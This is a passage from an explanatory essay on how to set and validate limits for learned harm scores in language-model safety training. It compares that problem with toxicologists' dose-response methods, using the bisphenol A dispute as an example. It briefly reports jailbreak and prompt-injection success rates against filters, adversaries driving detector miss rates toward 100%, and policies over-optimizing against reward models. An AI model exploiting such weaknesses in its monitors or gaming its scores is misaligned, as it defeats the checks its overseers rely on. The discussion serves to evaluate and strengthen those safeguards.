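During training, they require the average score plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay at or below the limit. The multiple is larger than a single statistical test would need, because training repeatedly checks the policy against the same prompts, which makes a lucky pass more likely. With batches of 128 answers, their formula gives a multiple of about 0.5. The second policy in the first table has an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 3, so it would score −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 and fail a limit of −3. The allowance for chance also discourages a wide spread of scores, although it penalizes unusually safe answers as well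 as unusually harmful ones.

After training, the policy answers $m$ prompts that played no part in training. If the answers have average score $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the policy passes when

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le d$$

where $t$ depends on the confidence level and is about 1.28 for 90%. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the average must be 0.1 points below the limit. If the policy fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution, and the developers can keep their old model.

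The formula assumes that averages of many scores follow a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality is an alternative that requires only that all scores fall within a known range, but using it raises the margin from 0.1 to 0.68 when that range is 40 points.

In 30 repetitions with a limit of zero and 90% confidence, every policy passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a large set of further prompts. At 95% confidence, thirty successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, so the result fits the promised maximum of 10% but doesn't establish a much lower rate. In another comparison, with one policy trained by each method at each of five limits, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new one met −9 and −12.

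The test does not measure the tail. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers score −4.1 and 10% score +6. The average is −3.09 and the required margin is 0.06, so a typical sample of 4,000 passes a limit of −3. Yet raters would label 11.4% of the answers harmful. The same method could test a tail measure, but with less precision. The worst 1% of 4,000 answers is only 40 answers. If their scores have a standard deviation of 5, the margin is about 1 point, compared with 0.1 for all 4,000 answers at the same standard deviation. A harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000 prompts will be missing from two thirds of samples of this size.

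The guarantee also depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. Chittepu and colleagues note that it can weaken when users rephrase requests to evade detection or when rare harmful prompts become common.

Even with the right prompts, a 95% guarantee that the average learned score is below the limit covers only sampling error. Raising the number of test prompts from 4,000 to 400,000 cuts the margin for sampling error to a tenth, but a cost model that gives a dangerous answer a score of −5 will still do so. On the Button task, enough test runs would have let the policy with the standard cost model pass at any confidence level, even though its true cost was 27% too high. Limits on tails, on dominance or on single answers have the same weakness if they use only the learned score. For the cost model in the 2025 paper, which has no stated anchor, even an exact average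 would leave the share of harmful answers unknown. A guarantee about that share requires human labels in the test.

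## Tying the score to observed harm

Developers can find out what a harm score means in practice by collecting answers from the policy, having people label each one harmful or harmless, and checking how often answers with each score are labeled harmful.

### Fitting harm against the score

Suppose people label 1,000 answers and get the results below. The predicted share of harmful labels is $\sigma(C)$, the probability that an anchored harm score $C$ is meant to represent.

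| Score near | Answers | Predicted share harmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 400 | 0.25% | 12 (3%) |
| −3 | 300 | 4.7% | 36 (12%) |
| 0 | 200 | 50% | 76 (38%) |
| 3 | 100 | 95.3% | 73 (73%) |

The scores put the answers in the right order but are too extreme at both ends. The usual correction is to fit a curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$P(\text{harmful label}) = \sigma(aC + b)$$

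Here $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$ fit well. A score of −3 then means a 12% chance of a harmful label, and a score of about −4.9 means a 5% chance.

A plot of the observed share against the predicted one is called a reliability curve, and for a calibrated model it follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number. It sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability and averages the gaps:

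$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert p_b - h_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ cases fall in bin $b$, $p_b$ is their average predicted probability and $h_b$ is the share that people labelled harmful. For the table above it is 0.08.

Developers have to put most of their labelling effort into answers with low scores, because they set limits in that range and harmful answers are rare there. The 12 harmful answers out of 400 are compatible with a true share between 1.6% and 5.2%. If the cost model's zero shifts between topics, a single curve will be too lenient for some topics and too strict for others, so developers also need enough labels to check each topic.

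### How well current scorers are calibrated

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked six general-purpose language models to flag the harmful texts among about 1,400 drawn from seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident, with calibration errors (the gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and the share it got right) from 0.13 to 0.37. Hu corrected this by dividing each model's log-odds by a constant, called a temperature, which is the same as fitting $a$ and leaving $b$ at zero. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With this correction, raw log-odds of −3, nominally a 4.7% chance of harm, became about 25% for the model with the lowest temperature and 42% for the one with the highest. The correction cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdicts.

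In the same test, models built as harm filters had an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) reduced their filter's error to 0.0875, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, by training it to choose the label, "safe" or "unsafe", that makes the whole text more probable. Errors are higher on BeaverTails, the dataset behind several of the cost models discussed above. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports errors of 0.23 to 0.29 for Llama Guard 3, even after retraining cut them by more than a third.

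These are all classifiers trained on labels. For scores learned from comparisons alone, the closest measurement comes from Schmidt and colleagues' work on search relevance. When they applied $\sigma$ to raw Bradley–Terry scores, the calibration error against the judge's yes-or-no answers was 0.371. After they corrected the shift and stretch for each query, the error was 0.017 against the judge's answers and 0.054 against 7,080 human grades. A score learned from comparisons can evidently be calibrated, but training alone should not be expected to calibrate it.

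A low calibration error can hide frequent mistakes on harmful texts, which are the ones that matter most. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest errors in Hu's test (0.127) but missed 54% of the harmful texts. Its error stayed low because it was right about most harmless texts and its confidence was moderate overall. The problem gets worse when harmful cases are rare. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in a document to hijack a language model. One detector had an error of 0.062 over all texts and 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so being completely wrong about every one could have added at most 0.072 to the overall error.

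Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Half of Hu's texts were harmful by design. Suppose a score means a 25% chance of harm in that sample, but only 1% of the texts in a chatbot's real traffic are harmful. If harmful and harmless texts each score as they did before, the same score now means about a 0.3% chance. The calibration curve therefore has to come from traffic similar to the chatbot's own. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes the same point about cut-offs chosen for their false alarm rate. Curated test prompts differ from what real users type, so a cut-off set on test prompts may interrupt real users far more often than intended.

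### Conformal risk control

Developers who only need a cut-off can skip the curve and use conformal risk control to get a guarantee directly from labels. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a form of the method that works for any bounded measure of harm.

The developers begin by choosing a tolerated rate, for example that at most 2% of requests may end with a harmful answer reaching the user. They collect $n$ answers that resemble future use and have people label them. For any cut-off on the harm score, they can count the harmful answers that would get through, and lowering the cut-off can only reduce that count. They then take the highest cut-off at which the count $k$ satisfies

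$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le 0.02$$

With 500 labelled answers, $k$ can be at most 9. If harm is graded up to a maximum $B$, the average harm $\hat R$ replaces the count, and the condition for a tolerated level $\alpha$ is $\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$.

The added 1 stands for the next, unlabelled answer, which the rule counts as harmful and let through. If that answer comes from the same source as the other 500, it is equally likely to be any of the 501. So if the cut-off keeps harmful answers that get through to at most 2% of all 501, the chance that the next answer is harmful and gets through is also at most 2%. Assuming the worst about the unlabelled answer can only make the cut-off stricter.

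Only the order of the scores matters, as with cut-offs chosen by their false alarm rate, so the score need not be calibrated or even accurate. But a poor scorer has to block many more harmless answers to meet the same target.

The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the developers might have drawn. For the one cut-off they get from 500 labels, the true rate will usually be between 1% and 3.4%. Very low targets also need very large samples. A tolerated rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labelled answers, none of them both harmful and below the cut-off.

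Overman and Bayati applied the method to PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose raters graded harm severity from 0 to 3. They kept 3,552 pairs in which the more helpful answer was also the more harmful one. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and whenever its preference was not clear enough, the system chose the safer answer. When they used 500 pairs to set the cut-off, the average excess severity stayed within every budget they tried, from 0.10 to 0.60 grades. However, the system used the human labels to identify the safer answer, and a deployed system would not have those labels.

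*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies its cut-off to whole conversations and stops a conversation when the harm score crosses it. The developers choose what share of attacks the system must stop before a harmful answer appears. This guarantee held in all 78 set-ups, and 60 labelled attacks gave nearly the same results as 416. The language models that had produced the conversations also supplied most of the labels, with some checks by hand.

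At cut-offs that interrupted 5% of harmless conversations, between 3% and 13% of the attacks written by language models still succeeded. For attacks written by people, the figure was 20% against an ordinary target model and 47% against one instructed to comply. A developer could therefore promise to stop 95% of human attackers, but the threshold needed would interrupt many more than 5% of ordinary users.

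Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out the least a system must withhold. Suppose a share $\mu$ of a model's answers is harmful and the target is at most $\alpha$ among the answers it releases. Even a perfect scorer must then hold back at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them. Raters marked 53.08% of the answers from Safe RLHF's starting model as harmful, so a 5% target would have meant withholding at least half of its answers. A filter can't replace a safer policy.

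All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Kotte set cut-offs for tasks such as question answering on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. With the cut-offs in use, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. When Zhang and colleagues tested types of attack that were missing from the labelled sample, their guarantee held in most cases but not all. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) therefore monitors incoming attempts and tests whether they could still come from the sources in the calibration data, or from a mixture of them. Developers can use such a warning to decide when to collect new labels, although some of the new attacks will have arrived by then.

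### What training does to the tie

Constrained training changes the policy in order to change its scores, so it makes the new answers differ from the labelled ones by design.

Suppose 95% of the reference model's answers with a score of −3 are ordinary, and 2% of these ordinary answers are harmful. The other 5% are calm, fluent medical answers whose errors the cost model misses, and 60% of these are harmful. An answer with a score of −3 then has a 4.9% chance of being harmful. Training rewards helpfulness, and the fluent medical answers look helpful, so they grow to 40% of the answers with that score. An answer with a score of −3 now has a 25% chance of being harmful, although the cost model hasn't changed and the policy still meets its limit.

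Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for general quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model played the part of the human raters, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised policies against the smaller models. The learned score kept rising, while the quality according to the large model rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by picking the best of many answers, the gain in true quality followed

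$$D\,(u - vD)$$

where $D$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $u$ and $v$ are constants for a given reward model. Quality peaks at $D = u/2v$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models and more training data postponed the decline but did not remove it.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used the peak as a limit. They trained a small dialogue model on two learned or automatic scores at once and tracked quality with a separate measure. For each score, they found the value beyond which further increases reduced quality, which they called a proxy point, and used multipliers to hold the score there. The proxy points depended on how the two scores were correlated, so they had to find them together. A later version of the method searched for the proxy points during a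 single training run.

This is one of the few thresholds on a learned score that comes from an outcome outside the score. For harm, it would be a minimum score rather than the usual maximum. If labelled harm falls from 6% to 2% as the average score drops from −2 to −5, but is back at 3% when the average reaches −8, the developers should stop training near −5. Liu and colleagues' average of −11.64 for the first Safe RLHF model shows that training can push the score far below the usual maximum. Nobody has published harm labels from during that training, so it is unknown whether the last several points of the drop made the model's answers any safer.

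Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later showed the same pattern in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. These methods also get worse when they move too far from the starting model, sometimes before completing one pass through the data. People who attack a filter are also optimising against its score, and in Biswas's tests an automated adversary raised the detectors' miss rate close to 100%.

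Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit the average human rating of the worst answers, for example the worst tenth, with 95% confidence in large samples. A fixed model writes several answers to each prompt, and they discard those whose machine score is above a cut-off. They set the cut-off using the worst human rating among the remaining answers, so the limit holds whichever of these the system picks, even if it picks by score.

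In a test on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2, the harm stayed within the target even when the machine's ranking agreed only moderately with the "human" one (a correlation of 0.57). Poorer agreement only increased the number of answers generated before one passed. An existing toxicity classifier simulated the human ratings, so this was a test of the mathematics more than of people's judgement. Because the guarantee applies to a fixed model, further training would require new ratings.

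Chen and colleagues also say that machine scores lack an inherent scale, and they suggest a way to make them readable. Each answer's new score would be the lowest tolerated risk at which the calibrated cut-off still lets it through. A limit on that scale would be expressed directly in terms of human ratings.

### What the labels measure

The meaning of a guarantee of "at most 2% harmful" depends on how several raters' opinions are combined into one label. Suppose three people label each of 1,000 answers from a policy. All three call 15 answers harmful, two call another 20 harmful, and only one calls a further 40 harmful. The harmful share is 1.5% if a harmful label requires all three raters, 3.5% if it requires two, and 7.5% if it requires one. The policy meets the 2% limit only under the first rule, and few papers discuss this choice.

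Some disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. Hu had two language models relabel 150 texts according to each benchmark's written policy, and their labels closely matched the originals (agreement of 0.87 and 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Judges given the policy disagreed little, though language models may agree with each other more readily than people do. Definitions also explain some apparent failures. The filter ShieldGemma missed half the harmful texts in Hu's test, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm.

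The severity grades that Overman and Bayati used carry more information than yes-or-no labels, but averaging them treats one grade 3 answer as equivalent to three grade 1 answers. Developers could avoid this by setting a separate limit on how often each grade may occur.

The harm a text does depends on who reads it and what they do next, so even a perfect label of the text doesn't measure that harm. A wrong dosage causes injury only if someone takes it. Instructions that anyone can find in a library add less danger than instructions that were previously unavailable. Chen and colleagues note that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 might be unacceptable at work but unobjectionable in a historical study. Two policies that each give 2% harmful answers can therefore cause very different amounts of harm.

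Biswas checked labels against consequences, which is unusual. He argued that a missed attack is only a disagreement with a label until someone shows that the attack works. He therefore ran the attacks on two live language models and measured how often they produced the intended behaviour, minus how often the same behaviour occurred without an attack. The detectors had missed most of the attacks that worked. Such a test is feasible when the target is a computer program. For harm to people, the corresponding evidence would be complaints, incident reports and follow-up studies of users, which arrive late and record only part of what happens.

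### When two judges disagree

Labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model judge the answers, but its ratings can be hard to interpret. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, against 0.13 for the trained scorers from Dai's group. The researchers conclude from this that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, and they recommend relying on the scorers.

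A correlation of 0.73 is high enough to raise suspicion about the judge, but a low correlation doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because random error in the scorers would also lower it. If half the variation in each score were noise, a true correlation of 0.26 would show up as 0.13. The correct correlation for these answers is unknown, and it could well be positive, since a garbled answer may be both useless and misleading.

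The paper's other results fit the researchers' explanation poorly. The multiplier barely affected the judge's ratings when the system picked among 20 finished answers, but the judge's harmlessness ratings did rise with the multiplier under three other methods, which steer the model word by word. If the judge rated only overall quality, those ratings should not have risen. The simpler explanation is that GPT-4o-mini can detect a large enough reduction in harm, and that choosing among 20 answers reduced harm only a little.

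The trained scorers aren't independent either. Dai's group includes some of the people who built BeaverTails. The system under test used a cost model trained on BeaverTails and was tested on prompts from the same dataset. If both cost models miss the same kind of harm, both will score it as gone. A few hundred human labels on the same answers, at each multiplier, would show which judge tracks harm better. Until someone collects those labels, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on either judge to set a limit.

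### Is a human label just another proxy?

A sceptic may object that human labels can't settle anything because they are also only a proxy for harm. Raters miss errors, get tired and follow a policy that other people wrote.

The reply is correct, and existing labels can be worse than the scores they are supposed to check. Schmidt and colleagues paid graders with relevant degrees to assess search results without seeing any scores. When the graders judged one document useful and another useless, the team's calibrated scores ranked the useful one higher 91% of the time. The benchmarks' own relevance labels did so 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

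But that comparison was only possible because the researchers collected better labels. Proxies differ in quality, and one can measure the difference. Suppose experts recheck a sample and find that the ordinary raters recognise 80% of harmful answers and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones. If the raters then label 2.6% of a policy's answers harmful, the true share by the experts' standard is

$$\frac{0.026 - 0.01}{0.80 - 0.01} = 2.0\%$$

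The experts can also be wrong, but they are likely to make fewer errors, and some of their judgements can be checked against outcomes such as Biswas's working attacks.

Fresh labels also have an advantage over the harm score because the policy has not been trained against them. That advantage shrinks if developers repeatedly use the same raters' labels to choose between policies, because they will end up favouring answers whose harm those raters don't notice. Developers should therefore keep some raters out of both training and tuning, as they would with test prompts.

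## How toxicologists derive a limit from dose–response data

Toxicologists begin with observed harm and work backwards to a dose. They give a substance to groups of animals at several doses, record the harm in each group, and look for a dose at which the harm is absent or small. Regulators divide this reference dose by safety factors, often 100 in total, to get the amount that a person may take in every day. (The European Food Safety Authority, EFSA, calls the reference dose a "reference point", and the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA, calls it a "point of departure".)

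The harm can be a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a rat has a tumour, or a measurement, such as the weight of its kidneys. Pathologists also grade damage as minimal, mild or moderate. Toxicologists can reduce these grades to yes or no, but EFSA's current guidance advises against it because information may be lost (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022, *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*). Most substances have several effects, and toxicologists normally base the limit on the critical effect, usually the relevant one that appears at the lowest dose. A dose too low to cause that effect should not cause the others either.

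### The highest dose without a visible effect

The older way to find a reference dose is to compare each treated group with an untreated control group. The highest tested dose without a statistically significant adverse effect is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL).

The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose with no statistically significant harmful effect, so it depends on the size of the study as well as on the substance. Suppose untreated rats never have liver damage, but a substance causes it in 3% of rats at a daily dose of 3 mg per kilogram of body weight, 9.5% at 10 mg, 26% at 30 mg and 63% at 100 mg. With 10 rats per group, a standard test finds a significant difference only if at least four rats in a treated group have liver damage. At 30 mg, an average of 2.6 do, so the study misses the effect about three times in four, and the NOAEL is usually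 30 mg. With 50 rats per group, five rats with liver damage are enough. The study then almost never misses the effect at 30 mg, and the NOAEL is 3 or 10 mg about equally often. The smaller study therefore usually gives a NOAEL three to ten times as high as the larger one.

EFSA's earlier guidance, *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), makes the same point about insensitive methods, which also detect only large effects. The UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT) advises the government on chemicals in food and consumer products. Its review of the methods, *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), notes that the NOAEL discourages larger and better studies, since a company that wants a high limit does better with a weak study.

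The NOAEL also has to be one of the doses tested, and it doesn't specify how much harm may be present at that dose. According to More and colleagues, the estimated effect there averages close to 10% for yes-or-no harms and 5% for measurements, but the undetected effect in a single study can be larger. Choosing a NOAEL involves judgment as well as statistics, since some assessors dismiss a small but statistically significant change as harmless, and others count a small, non-significant one as a warning. Hardy and colleagues mention ractopamine, a veterinary drug on which an international committee and an EFSA panel reached different decisions.

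### The benchmark dose

Crump proposed an alternative in 1984, and the EPA first used it for a published safe dose in 1995, for methylmercury. Toxicologists first state how much harm they are looking for, called the benchmark response. They then fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups and find the dose at which the curve reaches that response. This benchmark dose (BMD) can lie between the doses tested.

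For yes-or-no harms, toxicologists usually state the response as extra risk. If $P(d)$ is the share of animals harmed at dose $d$ and $P(0)$ the share harmed without any dose, then

$$\text{extra risk} = \frac{P(d) - P(0)}{1 - P(0)}$$

Extra risk is the share of otherwise healthy animals that a dose harms. If 20% of untreated rats have liver damage and 28% have it at some dose, then 80 of every 100 rats would have stayed healthy without the dose, and it harms 8 of those 80, so the extra risk is 10%.

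One common curve is

$$P(d) = P(0) + (1 - P(0))\,(1 - e^{-bd})$$

where $b$ expresses how potent the substance is. Putting this into the formula for extra risk leaves $1 - e^{-bd}$, so the background rate drops out. The invented liver toxin above follows this curve with $b = 0.01$ per mg/kg/day. Its BMD for 10% extra risk is $-\ln(0.9)/0.01$, or about 10.5 mg/kg/day.

A real study only estimates $b$. Suppose its results are also compatible with a more potent substance, up to about $b = 0.0176$. At that value the curve reaches 10% at 6 mg/kg/day, and toxicologists would use this lower bound, called the BMDL, as the reference dose. At 6 mg the best estimate of the extra risk is 5.8%, and the true extra risk is unlikely to be above 10%. A study with fewer rats would leave a wider range of plausible values and tend to give a lower BMDL, perhaps 3 mg. Better data therefore tend to raise the limit,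 so the incentive is the reverse of the one under the NOAEL.

The method is much the same for measurements. In an invented example from Hardy and colleagues, the fitted curve starts at a background value of 8.7. A 5% increase brings it to 9.14, which the curve reaches at a dose of 21.5. The lower bound on that dose is 18.

### Averaging over curves

Other curves might fit the same data equally well. A curve in which risk rises with the square of the dose could also pass through 10% at 10.5 mg/kg/day. But for an extra risk of one in 100,000, the linear curve gives a dose of 0.001 mg/kg/day, while the squared curve gives 0.1 mg/kg/day, a hundred times as much. No affordable animal study could show which curve is right.

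EFSA objected to this kind of extrapolation in its 2005 advice on substances that damage DNA and cause cancer. It recommended a benchmark response of 10% because this is about the smallest increase that most studies can detect, so little or no extrapolation beyond the data is needed. In 2009 EFSA extended the method to chemicals in general, with default responses of 10% for yes-or-no effects and 5% for effects measured on a continuous scale.

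Even within the range of the data, the choice of curve makes some difference. EFSA's 2017 guidance therefore recommended averaging several curves, with more weight on those that fit better, rather than choosing one. The 2022 guidance kept the averaging but moved to Bayesian statistics. Each curve starts with a probability of being right, normally the same for all, and the data then raise or lower it. The current set has eight curves for yes-or-no effects and 16 models for measurements, which combine the same eight shapes with each of two assumptions about how animals vary.

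The BMDL is the dose for which there is a 5% probability that the true BMD is lower. Suppose that, given the data, two dose–response curves have probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the first implies a 2% chance that the BMD is below 6 mg, and the second a 12% chance, the combined chance is $0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 12\% = 5\%$, so the BMDL is 6 mg. An analyst who used only the first curve would report a higher BMDL.

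Bayesian methods can also use earlier knowledge, such as how often untreated rats of the same strain develop liver damage. More and colleagues require assessors to decide before the analysis whether to use it, since choosing after seeing its effect on the result would amount to picking the answer.

The EPA's 2012 technical guidance instead tells assessors to pick a single well-fitting curve, on the grounds that averages are harder to interpret. For yes-or-no effects, it suggests reporting the dose for 10% extra risk so that people can compare chemicals, but it lets assessors choose the response case by case. For measurements without an agreed harmful change, it sets the response in standard deviations. If a liver enzyme averages 100 in untreated animals with a standard deviation of 20, a response of one standard deviation is a 20% change. In a laboratory where the standard deviation is 5,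 it is a 5% change. Recent versions of the EPA's software can do Bayesian averaging, but COT found that the agency still had no technical guidance on it.

As a result, European and American assessors can get different reference doses from the same data. In February 2026, COT published its own recommendation to use the benchmark dose alongside the NOAEL. Its members worried about "black box" software whose users don't understand the calculations. They also pointed out that some studies show an effect only at the highest dose, which may leave the NOAEL as the only workable method.

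### Where judgement enters

The size of the response is an obvious choice. For the invented liver toxin it changes the BMD as follows.

| Benchmark response (extra risk) | BMD in mg/kg/day |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5.1 |
| 10% | 10.5 |
| 20% | 22.3 |

For measurements, a uniform percentage makes little biological sense, because a 5% change matters more for liver weight than for a blood enzyme that can double or triple. EFSA therefore dropped its 5% default in 2022, although COT's 2026 report still lists it. Assessors now look first for an established value for the effect. If there is none, experts try to define the smallest change that matters biologically. If they can't, assessors should not base an intake limit on that effect. The 10% default for yes-or-no effects remains, and assessors have to justify any departure from it.

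The limit also depends on which studies assessors use. EFSA's guidance treats a study as clearly suitable for curve fitting when at least three levels of response differ significantly from one another, for example in the controls, a middle-dose group and a high-dose group. Many older studies used few doses because they were designed to identify a NOAEL. COT's members warned that assessors who keep only easily modelled studies may discard more informative ones.

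Choosing the critical effect can have far larger consequences than any of this.

### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A is used to make polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans, and small amounts get into food. In 2006 EFSA set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight. It cut this to a temporary 4 µg in 2015, based on changes in mouse kidney weight. In April 2023 it cut the limit again, to 0.2 nanograms (0.0002 µg), 20,000 times lower than the 2015 value (EFSA, 2023).

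The new critical effect was an increase in the share of Th17 cells, immune cells involved in inflammation, in young mice whose mothers had received bisphenol A during pregnancy and nursing. *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning of EFSA's panel. The table compares this derivation with the one from 2015. The older figures come from a COT (2026) statement and a COT discussion paper, *EFSA 2023 re-evaluation of the risk to public health from bisphenol A*. The new benchmark response and mouse dose come from *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, an analysis by Germany's Senate Commission on Food Safety. All doses are in µg per kilogram of body weight per day.

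| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in mice | Kidney weight | Share of Th17 cells |
| Benchmark response | 10% | 40% |
| BMDL in mice | 8,960 | 0.53 |
| Equivalent dose in humans | 609 | 0.0082 |
| Divided by | 150 | 50 |
| Tolerable daily intake | 4 | 0.0002 |

Nearly all of the cut comes from switching to a different effect, which lowered the dose in mice by a factor of about 17,000. A new conversion from mice to humans lowered the limit by a further factor of 4.4, while a smaller divisor raised it threefold. Together, these changes lowered the limit by a factor of about 25,000, or 20,000 after EFSA's rounding. Using a 40% benchmark response for Th17 cells made the cut smaller, because a 10% response would have given an even lower dose.

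The panel also asked its experts how likely it was that some relevant effect had a true BMD below the human-equivalent dose of 8.2 nanograms. Their averaged estimate was between 57% and 73%, though individual estimates varied widely. This is higher than the 5% chance a BMDL is supposed to leave because the 5% covers only the statistical uncertainty for one effect in one dataset, while the experts also had to consider poor studies, other effects, and whether animal findings apply to people. The panel included an extra factor of 2 in the divisor so that the true value would be about equally likely to lie above or below the adjusted dose.

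#### The objections

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) disagreed with EFSA strongly enough that European law required them to publish joint documents with it about their differences. The EMA is concerned because bisphenol A can leach from medicine packaging.

Critics object mainly to treating an increase in Th17 cells as harm, because the mice with more of these cells were not ill. EMA (2023) accepts that the number of cells rose, but wants direct evidence that such a rise leads to disease before it is used to set a limit. EFSA replies that the World Health Organization's definition of an adverse effect doesn't require visible disease. It concedes that Th17 cells have no direct causal link to the common type of allergy that works through IgE antibodies, but points to their role in psoriasis and some forms of asthma, and to later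 mouse studies that found the same increase at similar doses.

BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* also criticises the quality of the evidence. The mice in the key study lived in polycarbonate cages and ate feed that nobody had tested for bisphenol A, so they probably received more than the recorded dose. The conversion from mouse to human doses relied on a study that measured mouse blood for one hour, in one or two animals at a time. BfR thinks this conversion alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. A large American study in rats looked at more than 530 possible immune effects and found no harm, even at 25 mg per kilogram per day. EFSA replies that the American programme did not examine Th17 cells in mice.

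BfR derived its limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's, from reduced sperm counts in rats. It started from a BMDL of 26 µg per kilogram for a 10% response, according to COT's background paper *Evaluations by Regulatory bodies since the EFSA 2023 Opinion* (2025). BfR then combined ranges for each uncertainty instead of dividing by fixed factors, and concluded with 95% confidence that its limit protects 99% of the population.

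The objections to the key study seem to me strong, particularly the one about the cages, because an unknown dose is a serious flaw in a dose–response study. But rejecting the Th17 cell finding alone would not have changed the limit much. Lambré and colleagues report that effects on ovarian follicles, sperm motility and uric acid had BMDLs at most seven times higher. To get a limit near the old one, a critic has to reject these findings too or dispute the conversion to humans. EMA rejects the follicle and sperm findings, saying that they do not show reduced fertility. The dispute is therefore largely about whether regulators can base a limit on early biological changes or should wait for evidence of disease. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* argues that the weight of evidence supports EFSA's full 20,000-fold cut.

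#### What the choice decides

BfR estimates from EFSA's 2015 data that adults take in 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, and children and adolescents 40 to 870, excluding exposure from the thermal paper that the EU has since banned. All of these intakes are far below the 2015 limit, but even the lowest is 200 times EFSA's new limit. Some people's intake exceeds BfR's limit.

In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed four studies of bisphenol A's effects on sperm and testes and kept its NOAEL of 5 mg per kilogram. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* reports that agencies' tolerable intakes span a 250,000-fold range and cites the difficulty of choosing adequate studies as a main reason. In December 2024, the European Commission banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food, with transition periods. The scientific debate has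 continued, and COT issued a supplementary statement on bisphenol A in June 2026.

### The default response as a convention

A sceptic can object that a benchmark response of 10% is as much a convention as a limit of −3 on a harm score. The 10% comes from how many animals laboratories can afford and the effects that used to go unnoticed at the NOAEL, not from a view about how much liver damage is acceptable.

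The 10% level is a convention, but toxicologists state it publicly, and it refers to something people can count. Anyone who finds 10% too lax for the liver toxin can choose 5% and read a dose of 5.1 mg from the same curve. Nobody can tell from a NOAEL of 30 mg alone that a quarter of the rats at that dose have damaged livers. Similarly, nobody can recalculate a limit of −3 for a different level of harm unless someone has measured how much harm goes with each score.

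This defence is stronger for liver damage than for changes in Th17 cells. EFSA's 40% response was also public and measurable, but it did not settle the argument, because the agencies disagreed about whether the effect was harmful. The explicit method did show where they disagreed. BfR attributes the thousandfold gap between its limit and EFSA's to the choice of effect, the conversion from mice to humans and the treatment of uncertainty. Other scientists can check each of these separately.

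## Safety factors and margins of exposure

The invented liver toxin has a BMDL of 6 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Regulators would normally divide this by 100 and let people take in up to 0.06 mg/kg/day. The BMDL comes from laboratory rats, and the division allows for the chance that people in general, or some of them, are more sensitive than those rats.

### The factor of 100

Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the 100-fold safety factor in 1954. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces its history and describes the number as arbitrary. The factor originally covered differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the possibility that chemicals in food strengthen one another's effects. By the early 1980s regulators were treating it as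 10 for animal-to-human differences times 10 for differences among people, which left no allowance for mixtures.

In 1993 the toxicologist Renwick further split each factor of 10 into two parts, one for how fast the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a substance, and one for how strongly the tissues react to the amount that reaches them. The International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), a joint body of the World Health Organization and two other UN agencies, adopted a modified version in 1994.

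| | Handling the substance | Reacting to it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal to human | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Person to person | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |

Renwick conceded that his limited data would have supported a factor of 10 just for differences in how animal and human bodies handle a chemical. He fitted the component factors to the existing total so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

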